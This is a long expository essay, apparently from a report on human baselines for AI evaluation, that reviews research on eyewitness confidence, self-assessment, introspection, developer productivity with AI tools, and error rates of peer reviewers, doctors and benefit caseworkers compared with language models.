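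The 97% depends heavily on leaving out picks of fillers, whom the police already know to be innocent. In one of these experiments, about 85% of the picks made with 90–100% confidence were correct, which leaves 15 wrong picks in every 100. If those 15 came from fair six-person lineups without the culprit, only about 2.5 would fall on the suspect. The accuracy of suspect picks would then be 85 / (85 + 2.5), or 97%. The other 12.5 wrong picks would fall on fillers and drop out of the calculation, but the witnesses would be no better at recognising faces. The 97% is therefore the wrong human baseline for an AI system whose mistakes can't be ruled out in this way.

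Wixted and Wells limit their claim to adults and to the first test of a witness's memory. They also set five conditions, which they call *pristine*:

- The lineup contains only one suspect.
- The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
- The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may not be there.
- The person running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is.
- The witness states her confidence as soon as she makes her choice.

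High confidence is most obviously less reliable when the lineup is unfair. In an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right in 100% of suspect picks from fair lineups but only 80% from unfair ones. When Mickes and colleagues used an innocent suspect who looked almost identical to the culprit, the figure was about 70%. Accuracy also varies under fair conditions. Colloff and colleagues found only about 86% at high confidence, and Wixted and Wells could see no obvious reason for the lower figure.

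In the Houston lineups, Wixted and Wells had to estimate accuracy indirectly. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should attract no more picks than any one of the five fillers, so about three of the 72 suspects were probably innocent. That makes about 96% of the confident suspect picks correct.

This estimate fails if innocent suspects stood out in the Houston lineups. Nancy Steblay and Gary Wells himself later suggested that they might have. Wixted and Mickes fitted a statistical model that allowed for such bias and found no sign of it. Their check is useful, but it depends on the model correctly describing how witnesses choose.

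### How often the culprit is in the lineup

In most of these experiments, half of the lineups contained the culprit. If police put people in lineups on a hunch, the share will be lower and more of the suspects whom witnesses pick will be innocent. *Bayes' rule* shows how much this matters:

odds that the suspect is guilty after the pick = odds before the pick × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they pick innocent ones. At 50%, the odds before the pick are 1 to 1, so an accuracy of 97.1% implies a strength of 97.1 / 2.9, or about 33. For the least confident witnesses it is 63.7 / 36.3, or about 1.8. If these strengths stay the same, the accuracy of suspect picks changes as follows:

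| Lineups that contain the culprit | Accuracy at 90–100% confidence | Accuracy at 0–20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | 80% |
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

Nobody knows what share of most police forces' lineups contain the culprit. The model that Wixted and colleagues fitted to the Houston data put the share at 35%, which would mean that about two-thirds of the suspects were innocent. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects are in*, the researchers first tested the model on laboratory data that didn't identify which lineups contained the culprit, and it recovered the true figure of 50%. Wixted and Mickes repeated the test with a larger experiment and estimated 45% and 60%, where the true figures were 50% and 61%.

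The share may well be lower elsewhere. In one national survey, more than a third of US investigators said they needed no evidence against a person before putting him in a lineup. Another study examined 306 lineups in Northern California in which the witness identified someone. Police had no prior evidence in 40% of these cases and minimal evidence in another 30%.

### Replies and recent tests

Loftus and Greenspan (2017) welcomed the findings as important, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. But many police forces don't meet the five conditions, so it remains unclear how a jury should treat confidence in those cases. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) replied in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* that confidence can still be informative there, and that it may help a jury more than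 knowing how police ran the lineup. The results from unfair lineups only partly support this. Confidence usually remained somewhat informative, but a jury that expected confident witnesses to be 97% accurate would have trusted them far too much.

In one experiment, most people who had a poor view of a culprit seem to have known it. Ayala and colleagues showed 6,230 people a culprit from a simulated distance of between 10 and 210 feet. In Wixted and Mickes's reanalysis, highly confident suspect picks were right about 97% of the time overall and 89% of the time at 210 feet. About 33% of participants made such a pick at 10 feet, compared with fewer than 3% at 210 feet. In a similar experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, the accuracy of highly confident picks fell to 63% at 20 metres, but that figure is based on only 19 picks.

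Moore and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They showed 1,055 children and adults a theft in virtual reality and then tested them with lineups that met the pristine conditions. Suspect picks made by children at the highest level of confidence were right only about 56% of the time, estimated by the same method. The 213 adults made eight picks at that level, and all were wrong. However, Wixted and Wells had made their claim only for adults, and eight picks are too few to estimate a rate. The adults' results fit the prediction that confident picks become rare when memory is poor, but they don't support the claim that the few that remain are accurate.

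Other recent work suggests that confidence is a useful but incomplete guide to accuracy. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) looked at real cases in which police had shown the witness a single person instead of a lineup. More confident identifications tended to come with stronger independent evidence of guilt, but the evidence differed little between moderate and high confidence. Independent evidence is an imperfect measure of whether the witness was right. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (2025) found that correct identifications were faster than false ones, and recommends judging a witness by both confidence and speed.

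### John Dean's testimony and the errors of language models

Some AI researchers argue that the false statements of language models resemble human memory errors. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers the term *confabulations* to *hallucinations* because people confabulate too, according to TeamDay's online glossary *Confabulation*. His example is President Nixon's former lawyer, John Dean. In 1973, Dean described White House meetings about the Watergate cover-up to a Senate committee in such detail that reporters compared him to a tape recorder. He didn't know that Nixon had been recording the meetings.

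In a 1981 paper, Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. Dean had said that at one of them, in September 1972, Nixon said his chief of staff had kept him posted on Dean's work, and that he was pleased the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the organisers of the break-in. According to the transcript, Nixon said neither. Dean remembered the other meeting, in March 1973, better, especially the part where he delivered a report he had prepared. Neisser concluded that Dean was often wrong about who said what, and when, but right about the most important facts, that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it.

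The comparison with language models holds in some ways. Dean was apparently trying to tell the truth, and his false details sounded as convincing as his true ones. A language model can likewise invent a court case as fluently as it describes a real one. In both cases, people can't treat detail as a sign of accuracy. Hinton also argues that models generate sentences from numerical connection strengths rather than from stored copies of the text they learned from, much as people rebuild a memory instead of replaying it.

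Dean had been in the room, though, and his errors were distortions of real conversations. A model that invents a court case may have no real case behind it, and then there is no correct gist for a lawyer to recover. A closer human parallel may be patients who confabulate in the psychiatric sense. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (Beren, 2023) gives the example of people with amnesia who invent a plausible story about an event instead of admitting that they don't remember it. But these patients have brain damage, so their errors don't show that healthy people confabulate as often. Similar errors can also have different causes, so neither Dean's errors nor the patients' show that a model produces its errors in the same way as a brain.

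AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate* quotes a correspondent named Brender, who defines confabulation as generating a false memory without intending to deceive. He objects that talk of intention makes a machine sound alive.

An investigator can also do more after a model's error than after a witness's. Once a leading question or an officer's praise has influenced a witness, nobody can recover the answer she would have given before. A misleading prompt usually affects a language model only within that conversation, unless the system saves notes for later ones. A tester can start a new conversation, ask the same question a hundred times in different words, and measure how often the model gets it wrong.

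## How well people judge their own competence and their own reasons

Psychologists have found that people are often poor at judging their own competence and at knowing what led them to a decision, though psychologists disagree about how poor. A company that needs people to check an AI system's answers can ask candidates how well they know the subject, and can later ask them why they rejected an answer, but these questions only help if people can judge their own skill and reasons accurately.

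### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who are bad at something often can't tell, because judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it without noticing.

They ran four studies with students at Cornell University. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. In the others, students took tests of logic or grammar with definite right answers. The students then estimated their percentile, which is roughly the percentage of fellow students they had beaten. The researchers sorted them into quarters by their actual scores:

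| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

On the joke test, the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th. This pattern is now called the *Dunning-Kruger effect*. On all three tests in the table, the bottom quarter still ranked themselves lower than the top quarter ranked themselves, so the effect doesn't mean that the worst performers think they are the best.

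### Regression to the mean

When two measures are only loosely related, people at the extreme of one will on average be closer to the middle on the other, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. It virtually guarantees that the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves, as Kruger and Dunning acknowledged. But they argued that regression alone should make the top quarter underestimate themselves by just as much. On the logic test, the bottom quarter overestimated themselves by 50 points, while the top quarter underestimated themselves by only 18.

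Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller replied in 2002 that regression could produce the whole pattern if most people also think they are better than average. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) credit them with starting the statistical attack on the effect. Suppose that every student, strong or weak, follows the same rule on average:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.1 × (actual percentile − 50)

Students typically think they are above average (the 65), and their estimates barely rise with their skill (the 0.1). The bottom quarter have an average percentile of 12.5, so their average estimate is 65 − 3.75, or about 61. The top quarter have an average percentile of 87.5, so theirs is about 69. These estimates are almost the same as the 62 and 68 in the logic study, even though weak students in this example have as much insight as strong ones. If we replace the 65 with 50, the estimates become about 46 and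 54, and both groups are wrong by about 34 points.

The example works only because it assumes everyone is a poor judge of their own rank. If Krueger and Mueller are right, weak performers aren't unusually deluded, but an employer still can't learn much by asking people how they compare with others.

The errors also look smaller in raw scores. On the logic test, the bottom quarter got 9.6 of 20 questions right but thought they got 14.2, while the top quarter got 16.9 but thought they got 14.0. An article in Fortune (2023) rounds these figures and calls them "not terrible self-assessment by either group".

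Gignac and Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount whether it was high or low. Hiller (2023) objects that this result probably comes from how the two researchers converted people's answers into IQ points. One of the psychologists who wrote the 1999 paper replies to critics in The Psychologist that many ways of testing the idea avoid the regression problem.

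### Evidence that regression doesn't explain

Two of Kruger and Dunning's experiments avoid much of the regression problem. In one, a few weeks after the grammar test, they asked 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter to grade five classmates' tests. The grades the weak students gave correlated less with the true scores (0.37, compared with 0.66 for the strong students), and their errors over the five tests added up to 17.4 questions, compared with 9.2. This finding comes from only 36 people, but it is the closest to the work of checking AI output, because the students were judging answers that somebody else had written.

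The other experiment used ten card puzzles. In one, participants see four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, but many people choose A and 7. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5.

Kruger and Dunning then gave half the students a short lesson in solving such puzzles, and asked everyone to go back over their own answers and say which were right. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The trained students also lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

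The top quarter judged 9.9 of their answers correctly, but this shows little about their self-knowledge because they had solved every puzzle and only had to assume that all their answers were right. The effect of the lesson is better evidence, since both groups of weak students had got nearly everything wrong. It supports the modest claim that people need to know a subject to see their mistakes in it.

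People don't overrate themselves at everything. Kruger and Dunning point out that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. To overrate themselves, people need to know enough to produce an answer that seems right. Most of the workers who rejected the correct BlackBerry figure in Beck and colleagues' experiment probably knew that much.

### Self-ratings and measured skill

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's self-ratings with tests, grades or supervisors' judgements. The average correlation was 0.29. If self-ratings and skill both follow bell curves, the person with the higher self-rating in a random pair is the more skilled about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a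 similar correlation of 0.32.

The figure varied widely between skills. It was 0.63 for language competence, where learners get constant feedback, and 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions, where they get little. People judged themselves more accurately when asked about a specific task than about general ability (0.28 against 0.18). Those who rated themselves after taking a test were hardly more accurate than those who rated themselves beforehand (0.29 against 0.27).

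The correlation is weak partly because the tests measure skill imperfectly. When researchers corrected for this in ten of the meta-analyses, the average correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.35. A correlation also can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low, because it would stay the same if everyone added 20 points to their self-rating.

Doctors seem to be no better than other people at judging their own competence. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies of practising doctors, trainees and similar health professionals. In 13 of 20 comparisons, self-ratings had little, no or an inverse relationship with an outside measure. The relationship was positive in the other seven. Among 93 practitioners who injected a model knee, the more confident ones tended to do slightly worse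 (correlation −0.25). But doctors who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox did better on test cases of it.

Doctors may judge themselves better than the count of 13 out of 20 suggests. One of the 13 was a study of 67 general practitioners in New Zealand, whose self-ratings correlated with their test scores at about 0.2. That correlation was not statistically significant in such a small group, but it is close to the 0.22 that Zell and Krizan report for medical skills. The studies were also of mixed quality, and only one reported keeping the outside assessor unaware of the doctor's self-rating. Even so, a hospital choosing doctors to review AI diagnoses would learn more from giving them a short test than from asking them how good they are.

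### Knowing why you decided

A reviewer who can spot errors may still be wrong about why she rejected an answer. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

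Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out their reasons for a choice from general ideas about what usually causes such choices, like the idea that shoppers pick stockings for their quality. They noted that outsiders who only heard a situation described often gave the same reasons as the people in it.

Their critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of the experiments asked people about differences between groups, although each person had been in only one group and couldn't compare them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking while they do a task, and go wrong mainly when asked to explain it later. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers had looked at the stockings from left to right and favoured the latest pair when they saw no difference.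 Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked, so they could truthfully deny that it was their reason.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In 3 of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed at most 26% of the switches, including those they reported only afterwards. When they didn't notice, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the wrong photograph showed. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. When they described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing,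 84% said they would have spotted the switch.

People may care little about which stranger's face they prefer, or feel awkward about contradicting an experimenter. How they are questioned also makes a large difference. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an interviewer first helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen, and these participants noticed 80% of the switches. So people can often recover more about a decision than they normally report, but a form with a box for "reason for rejection" doesn't give them that help.

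Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues used a similar trick in 2016 to study how people judge arguments. Participants solved reasoning problems and defended their answers, then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was actually their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it. They rejected it more often when their original answer was wrong, so some of their extra strictness was useful. But they probably thought they were judging the argument on its merits both times.

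### Software developers who thought AI had made them faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared what people believed about AI's effect on their work with its measured effect. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers recorded how long the work took and afterwards estimated how much AI had changed their times. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

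| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers had used the tools for months and still got the direction of the effect wrong. They did have a fair idea of which tasks were long, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so to judge AI's effect they had to imagine one of the two times. Some also found work with AI less tiring, and may have thought it was faster for that reason.

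The measured times came from the developers' own logs, which the researchers could partly check against screen recordings. Logging the time you just spent on a task is much easier than judging how long it would have taken another way. The size of the slowdown is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their large, complex projects very well, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI slows down other programmers.

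The result also doesn't describe today's tools, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) ran a second experiment, starting in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. It thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026 but can't say by how much.

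People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant said AI tools had made them three times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

Kwa (2026), a METR staff member, estimated productivity from the amount of code people produced instead of asking them. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this he calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because developers in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was forecast to take when they could use AI.

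### Surveys about catching AI errors

People's estimates of how often they catch an AI system's mistakes are even less reliable than their estimates of how much time it saves, because developers could time their work, while reviewers don't know about the mistakes they miss.

The reviewer described earlier, who checked 100 outputs, caught 9 of the 20 errors and rejected 8 correct outputs. She believes she found 17 errors and missed none. If a survey asks what share of the AI's errors she catches, she can honestly answer "nearly all", although her detection rate is 45%. The 8 correct outputs she rejected make her feel more vigilant, because she remembers them as errors she caught. If she later discovers a few of the errors she missed, she may lower her answer, but only to account for those few.

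Experts can make the same mistake, as the developers in METR's trial did. They may well miss fewer errors, but their survey answers don't show how many they miss. Surveying more people makes the average answer more precise but doesn't reveal the errors they all missed.

A survey can still show how often people say they check AI output and which kinds of error they have come across, but measuring the share of errors they catch requires an experiment like Beck and colleagues'.

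## How often trained people err at work now given to AI

The best-known experiment with planted errors tested peer reviewers, the scientists who check a paper before a journal publishes it. In 2026, another team gave the same papers to language models. Researchers and auditors have used other methods to measure human error in medical diagnosis and welfare payments.

### Planted errors in medical papers

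Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They took three reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and added nine major and five minor errors of method to each. Journals had already published the reports, so the researchers removed the authors' names and other identifying details, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 of the reviewers assessed each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

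On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Individual results varied a lot. On the first paper the standard deviation was 1.9, so finding either one error or four was fairly typical. Some reviewers had attended a training session or worked through a self-taught course, but neither helped much.

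In October 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues released a preprint in which 15 language models took the same test. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors and the weakest found more than half. It gives 27% for the human reviewers, slightly lower than the 29% to 33% in the original study, presumably because that figure also includes the minor errors.

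The models might have done well because the old papers, or discussions of them, were in their training data. To check this, Rust's team put the same 14 kinds of error into 58 trial reports from 2026, most of which came out after the models' training ended. The models had no internet access, and the best result was 99%. Gomenyuk (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, adds that two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written them. Anthropic makes both judges and the winning model, so the judges might have favoured that model's style, but with a fixed key this could have changed the marks only slightly.

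Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because a language model doesn't stop looking for errors. Nobody had asked the BMJ's reviewers to list every error, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to read on. A reviewer who could recognise all nine major errors but wrote her rejection after the third would score 33%, about the same as the real reviewers, although the journal would lose nothing.

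Stopping early after deciding to reject a paper can't explain all of the missed errors, because reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. The error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, which means that the researchers had not left it to chance who got which treatment. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

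*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) suggests how much better people do when somebody tells them what to look for. In this study, 119 early-career reviewers took a short online course and then used a checklist to judge whether a trial report gave enough information on each of several points, such as how the researchers had randomised the patients. Most were doctors, and only 16% had any training in peer review. The study compared their verdicts with the usual peer review of the same manuscripts:

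| | Inadequately reported points flagged | Adequately reported points flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career reviewers with a checklist | 84% | 37% |
| Usual peer review | 19% | 20% |

The usual reviewers criticised adequate points about as often as inadequate ones, so an editor couldn't use their criticism to tell the two apart. Shah's objection applies here too, because nobody had asked them to comment on every point. Missing information is probably easier to spot than a planted flaw, so the 84% isn't directly comparable with the models' 96%. But the 84% does suggest that much of the gap between 27% and 96% comes from how people search a paper, and that a checklist could close part of it.

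The checklist also produced many false alarms, and so did the models, which reported faults in 14% to 29% of the control papers without planted errors. Suppose an editor uses a model to check 100 trial reports, 10 of them seriously flawed. If the model catches 96% of the flawed reports and raises a false alarm on 14% of the sound ones, it will flag about 10 flawed reports and 13 sound ones, so more than half of its warnings will be wrong. With a false alarm rate of 29%, it will flag about 26 sound reports.

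Some of those alarms may have been justified, because published papers can have real flaws. The models' most common criticism of the unaltered papers, some of which came from leading medical journals, was that the conclusions went further than the results. Where that was true, a real flaw was scored as a false alarm. We know what share of errors the BMJ's reviewers found, but we have no comparable rate of false alarms for them.

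Clinical trials follow strict rules, so a program can find departures from them fairly easily. For *FLAWS*, a benchmark that Shah helped build, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in scientific papers that undermined the papers' main claims. The best model tested, GPT-5, identified only 39.1% of the errors. Newer models would probably do better, but the result is a reason not to expect 96% on every kind of paper.

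### Rating each criticism

Experiments with planted errors show what reviewers miss but reveal little about whether their other comments are right. To test this, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms. Some came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists in the papers' fields spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, or nearly ten minutes on each.

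The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the paper had the problem and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then rated how much each correct criticism mattered. For those that mattered at least marginally, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

The AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Yet GPT-5.2 scored higher on a composite of all three ratings, 60.0% to 48.2%. Suppose, for example, that a person and a model each make 100 criticisms. The person gets 90 right, and 50 of those are also important and well supported. The model gets 85 right, and 60 of those are also important and well supported. The model has the higher error rate (15% against 10%), but its review contains more useful criticisms.

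The top-rated human was the best of up to three reviewers, so GPT-5.2 had to beat a high standard. The other two models did about as well as that person, and all three did better than the lowest-rated human on every measure. But the set-up helped the models. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained 8.8 on average, and a reviewer limited to five will tend to leave out the trivial ones. The models also quoted the paper under each point, which human reviewers seldom do, and this must have helped their ratings for evidence.

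The human reviewers also left out most of the points their colleagues raised. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that the first had made, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. Reviewers can reasonably choose different points to write about, so an omission isn't always an error. Inconsistent final decisions are harder to excuse. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently judged the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

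*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reached a conclusion much more favourable to AI. The study collected 134 reviews of 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on researchers' drafts before submission to a journal. These human reviews seem to have been unusually good, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper, and GPT-5.5 compared Claude's review with the human one.

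GPT-5.5 picked the AI review as the better one in every pair, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* (2026). Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, or 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten. King said he and Worthington had expected to find a good case for human reviewers, and the result is awkward for the service they studied.

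An editor can prefer the clearer of two reviews even if both miss the paper's worst mistake, so preferences don't measure error rates. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones, and no invented sources. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had found AI reviewers wrong more often than the best human.

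Several differences between the two studies could explain this. King and Worthington used a newer model and compared it with whichever expert had reviewed the draft, not with the best of three. The papers differed too. Kim and colleagues studied natural science and medicine, where many of the models' mistakes came from not knowing the methods of a narrow subfield. Their models also lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, whereas King and Worthington's model worked from the manuscript alone. Without a test of the same models on both sets of papers, we can't tell which difference matters most.

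Other recent comparisons also give conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing who had written each review. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, accepts that the machines did better on practically every measure in the Harvard study but thinks its conclusions go too far. His objection has some force, since much of the case for them rests on one language model's assessment of another's work.

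### Diagnosis in the emergency room and on paper

The study behind Semafor's headline about AI outperforming doctors appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients. In one case, the model correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the illness.

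The comparison with doctors covered 76 cases. The hardest stage was triage, when a patient has just arrived and staff know least. Two attending physicians made their own diagnoses, and judges scored all the answers without knowing whether a doctor or the model had given them:

| | Right at triage | Error rate | Cases right out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 67% | 33% | 51 |
| One doctor | 55% | 45% | 42 |
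| The other doctor | 50% | 50% | 38 |

The model was right in nine more cases than the better doctor. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 56% to 77% for the model and from about 44% to 66% for that doctor. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these overlapping ranges suggest, because the model and the doctors diagnosed the same patients.

Doctors in a real emergency room can examine the patient, order tests and change their minds, so an error rate of 45% or 50% at triage doesn't mean that hospitals send half of their emergency patients home with the wrong diagnosis. Emergency physicians might also have done better than these two specialists in internal medicine. Still, the study used the same cases and judges for the doctors and the model, so it at least shows that the task was hard for both.

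The JAMA Network Open study behind the Euronews headline did not test doctors. Its failure rate of more than 80% applies to the early stage of a case, when several diagnoses are still possible, and the marking was strict.

Strict marking can turn mostly correct work into a high failure rate. Suppose a model must decide whether each of eight possible diagnoses belongs on a list, and it passes only if all eight decisions are right. If it gets each decision right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass about 17% of cases (0.8⁸) and fail 83%. With partial credit, the same answers would score 80%. A doctor who made half as many mistakes, getting 90% of the decisions right, would still fail 57% of cases under strict marking.

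### Food-assistance payments

Most administrative work has no published error rate, but every year the US government audits the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 42 million people buy food. Caseworkers in each state work out a household's benefits from its income, size and costs. State reviewers then recalculate the benefits for a random sample of cases, using fresh evidence, and federal reviewers check some of their work.

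The US Department of Agriculture reported a national *payment error rate* of 10.93% for the 2024 fiscal year, with 9.26 points from overpayments and 1.67 from underpayments. State rates ranged from about 3% in South Dakota to about 25% in Alaska, so people doing much the same job under the same federal programme can have very different error rates.

The department adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. If a state owes two households $300 each but pays one $400 and the other $200, it has paid the right total, but its error rate is 200 / 600, or 33%. The audit excludes small errors (up to $56 a month in 2024).

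The 10.93% alone is not enough to compare an AI system with SNAP caseworkers. It is a share of the money, not of the decisions, so a few large mistakes can raise it as much as many small ones. It also includes errors that began with the household, such as a family forgetting to report a pay rise, and an AI system working from the same form would make the same mistake.

The auditors can also be wrong. The department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because it had found the reviews in most states unreliable. States have a reason to be lenient in their own reviews, since a high error rate can cost them money. An official error rate therefore depends partly on how strictly the reviewers looked for errors.

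### Counting errors that nobody had counted

Trained people made many errors in all of these studies, but their error rates depend heavily on the task and on what counts as an error. The BMJ's reviewers missed 73% of the planted errors, the two doctors got about half of their first diagnoses wrong, and SNAP misspent or withheld 11 cents for every dollar it paid. These figures count different things (planted errors, first diagnoses and dollars), so they don't show that reviewers are worse at their jobs than caseworkers.

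SNAP is unusual in measuring its errors every year. Schroter and colleagues tested peer reviewers long before language models could review a paper, but Rust's team still had to use those 2008 results as its human baseline. The *Science* study counted the two doctors' mistakes to provide a comparison for the model.

Language models have also made it easier to look for human errors that nobody was counting. *To Err Is Human: Systematic Quantification of Errors in Published AI Papers* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used one to search peer-reviewed papers for objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures. The average NeurIPS paper contained 3.8 such errors in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* (2026). Some of these may be false alarms, and longer papers would contain more errors even if their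 authors were just as careful.

Qazinform also reports that Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist, used an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. Its predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a standard reference database that dates back more than 75 years. Pios first assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original scientific papers, he found that the errors were in the database.

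## What makes a human baseline a fair comparison

A human baseline is fair only if people do the same task as the AI, under similar conditions and with the same scoring. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure reliably how people and AI differ, although claims of "superhuman" performance are common. Their framework and checklist cover how to design, carry out and report a baseline. Decisions at each stage can change the human score a great deal.

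### Average, best or panel

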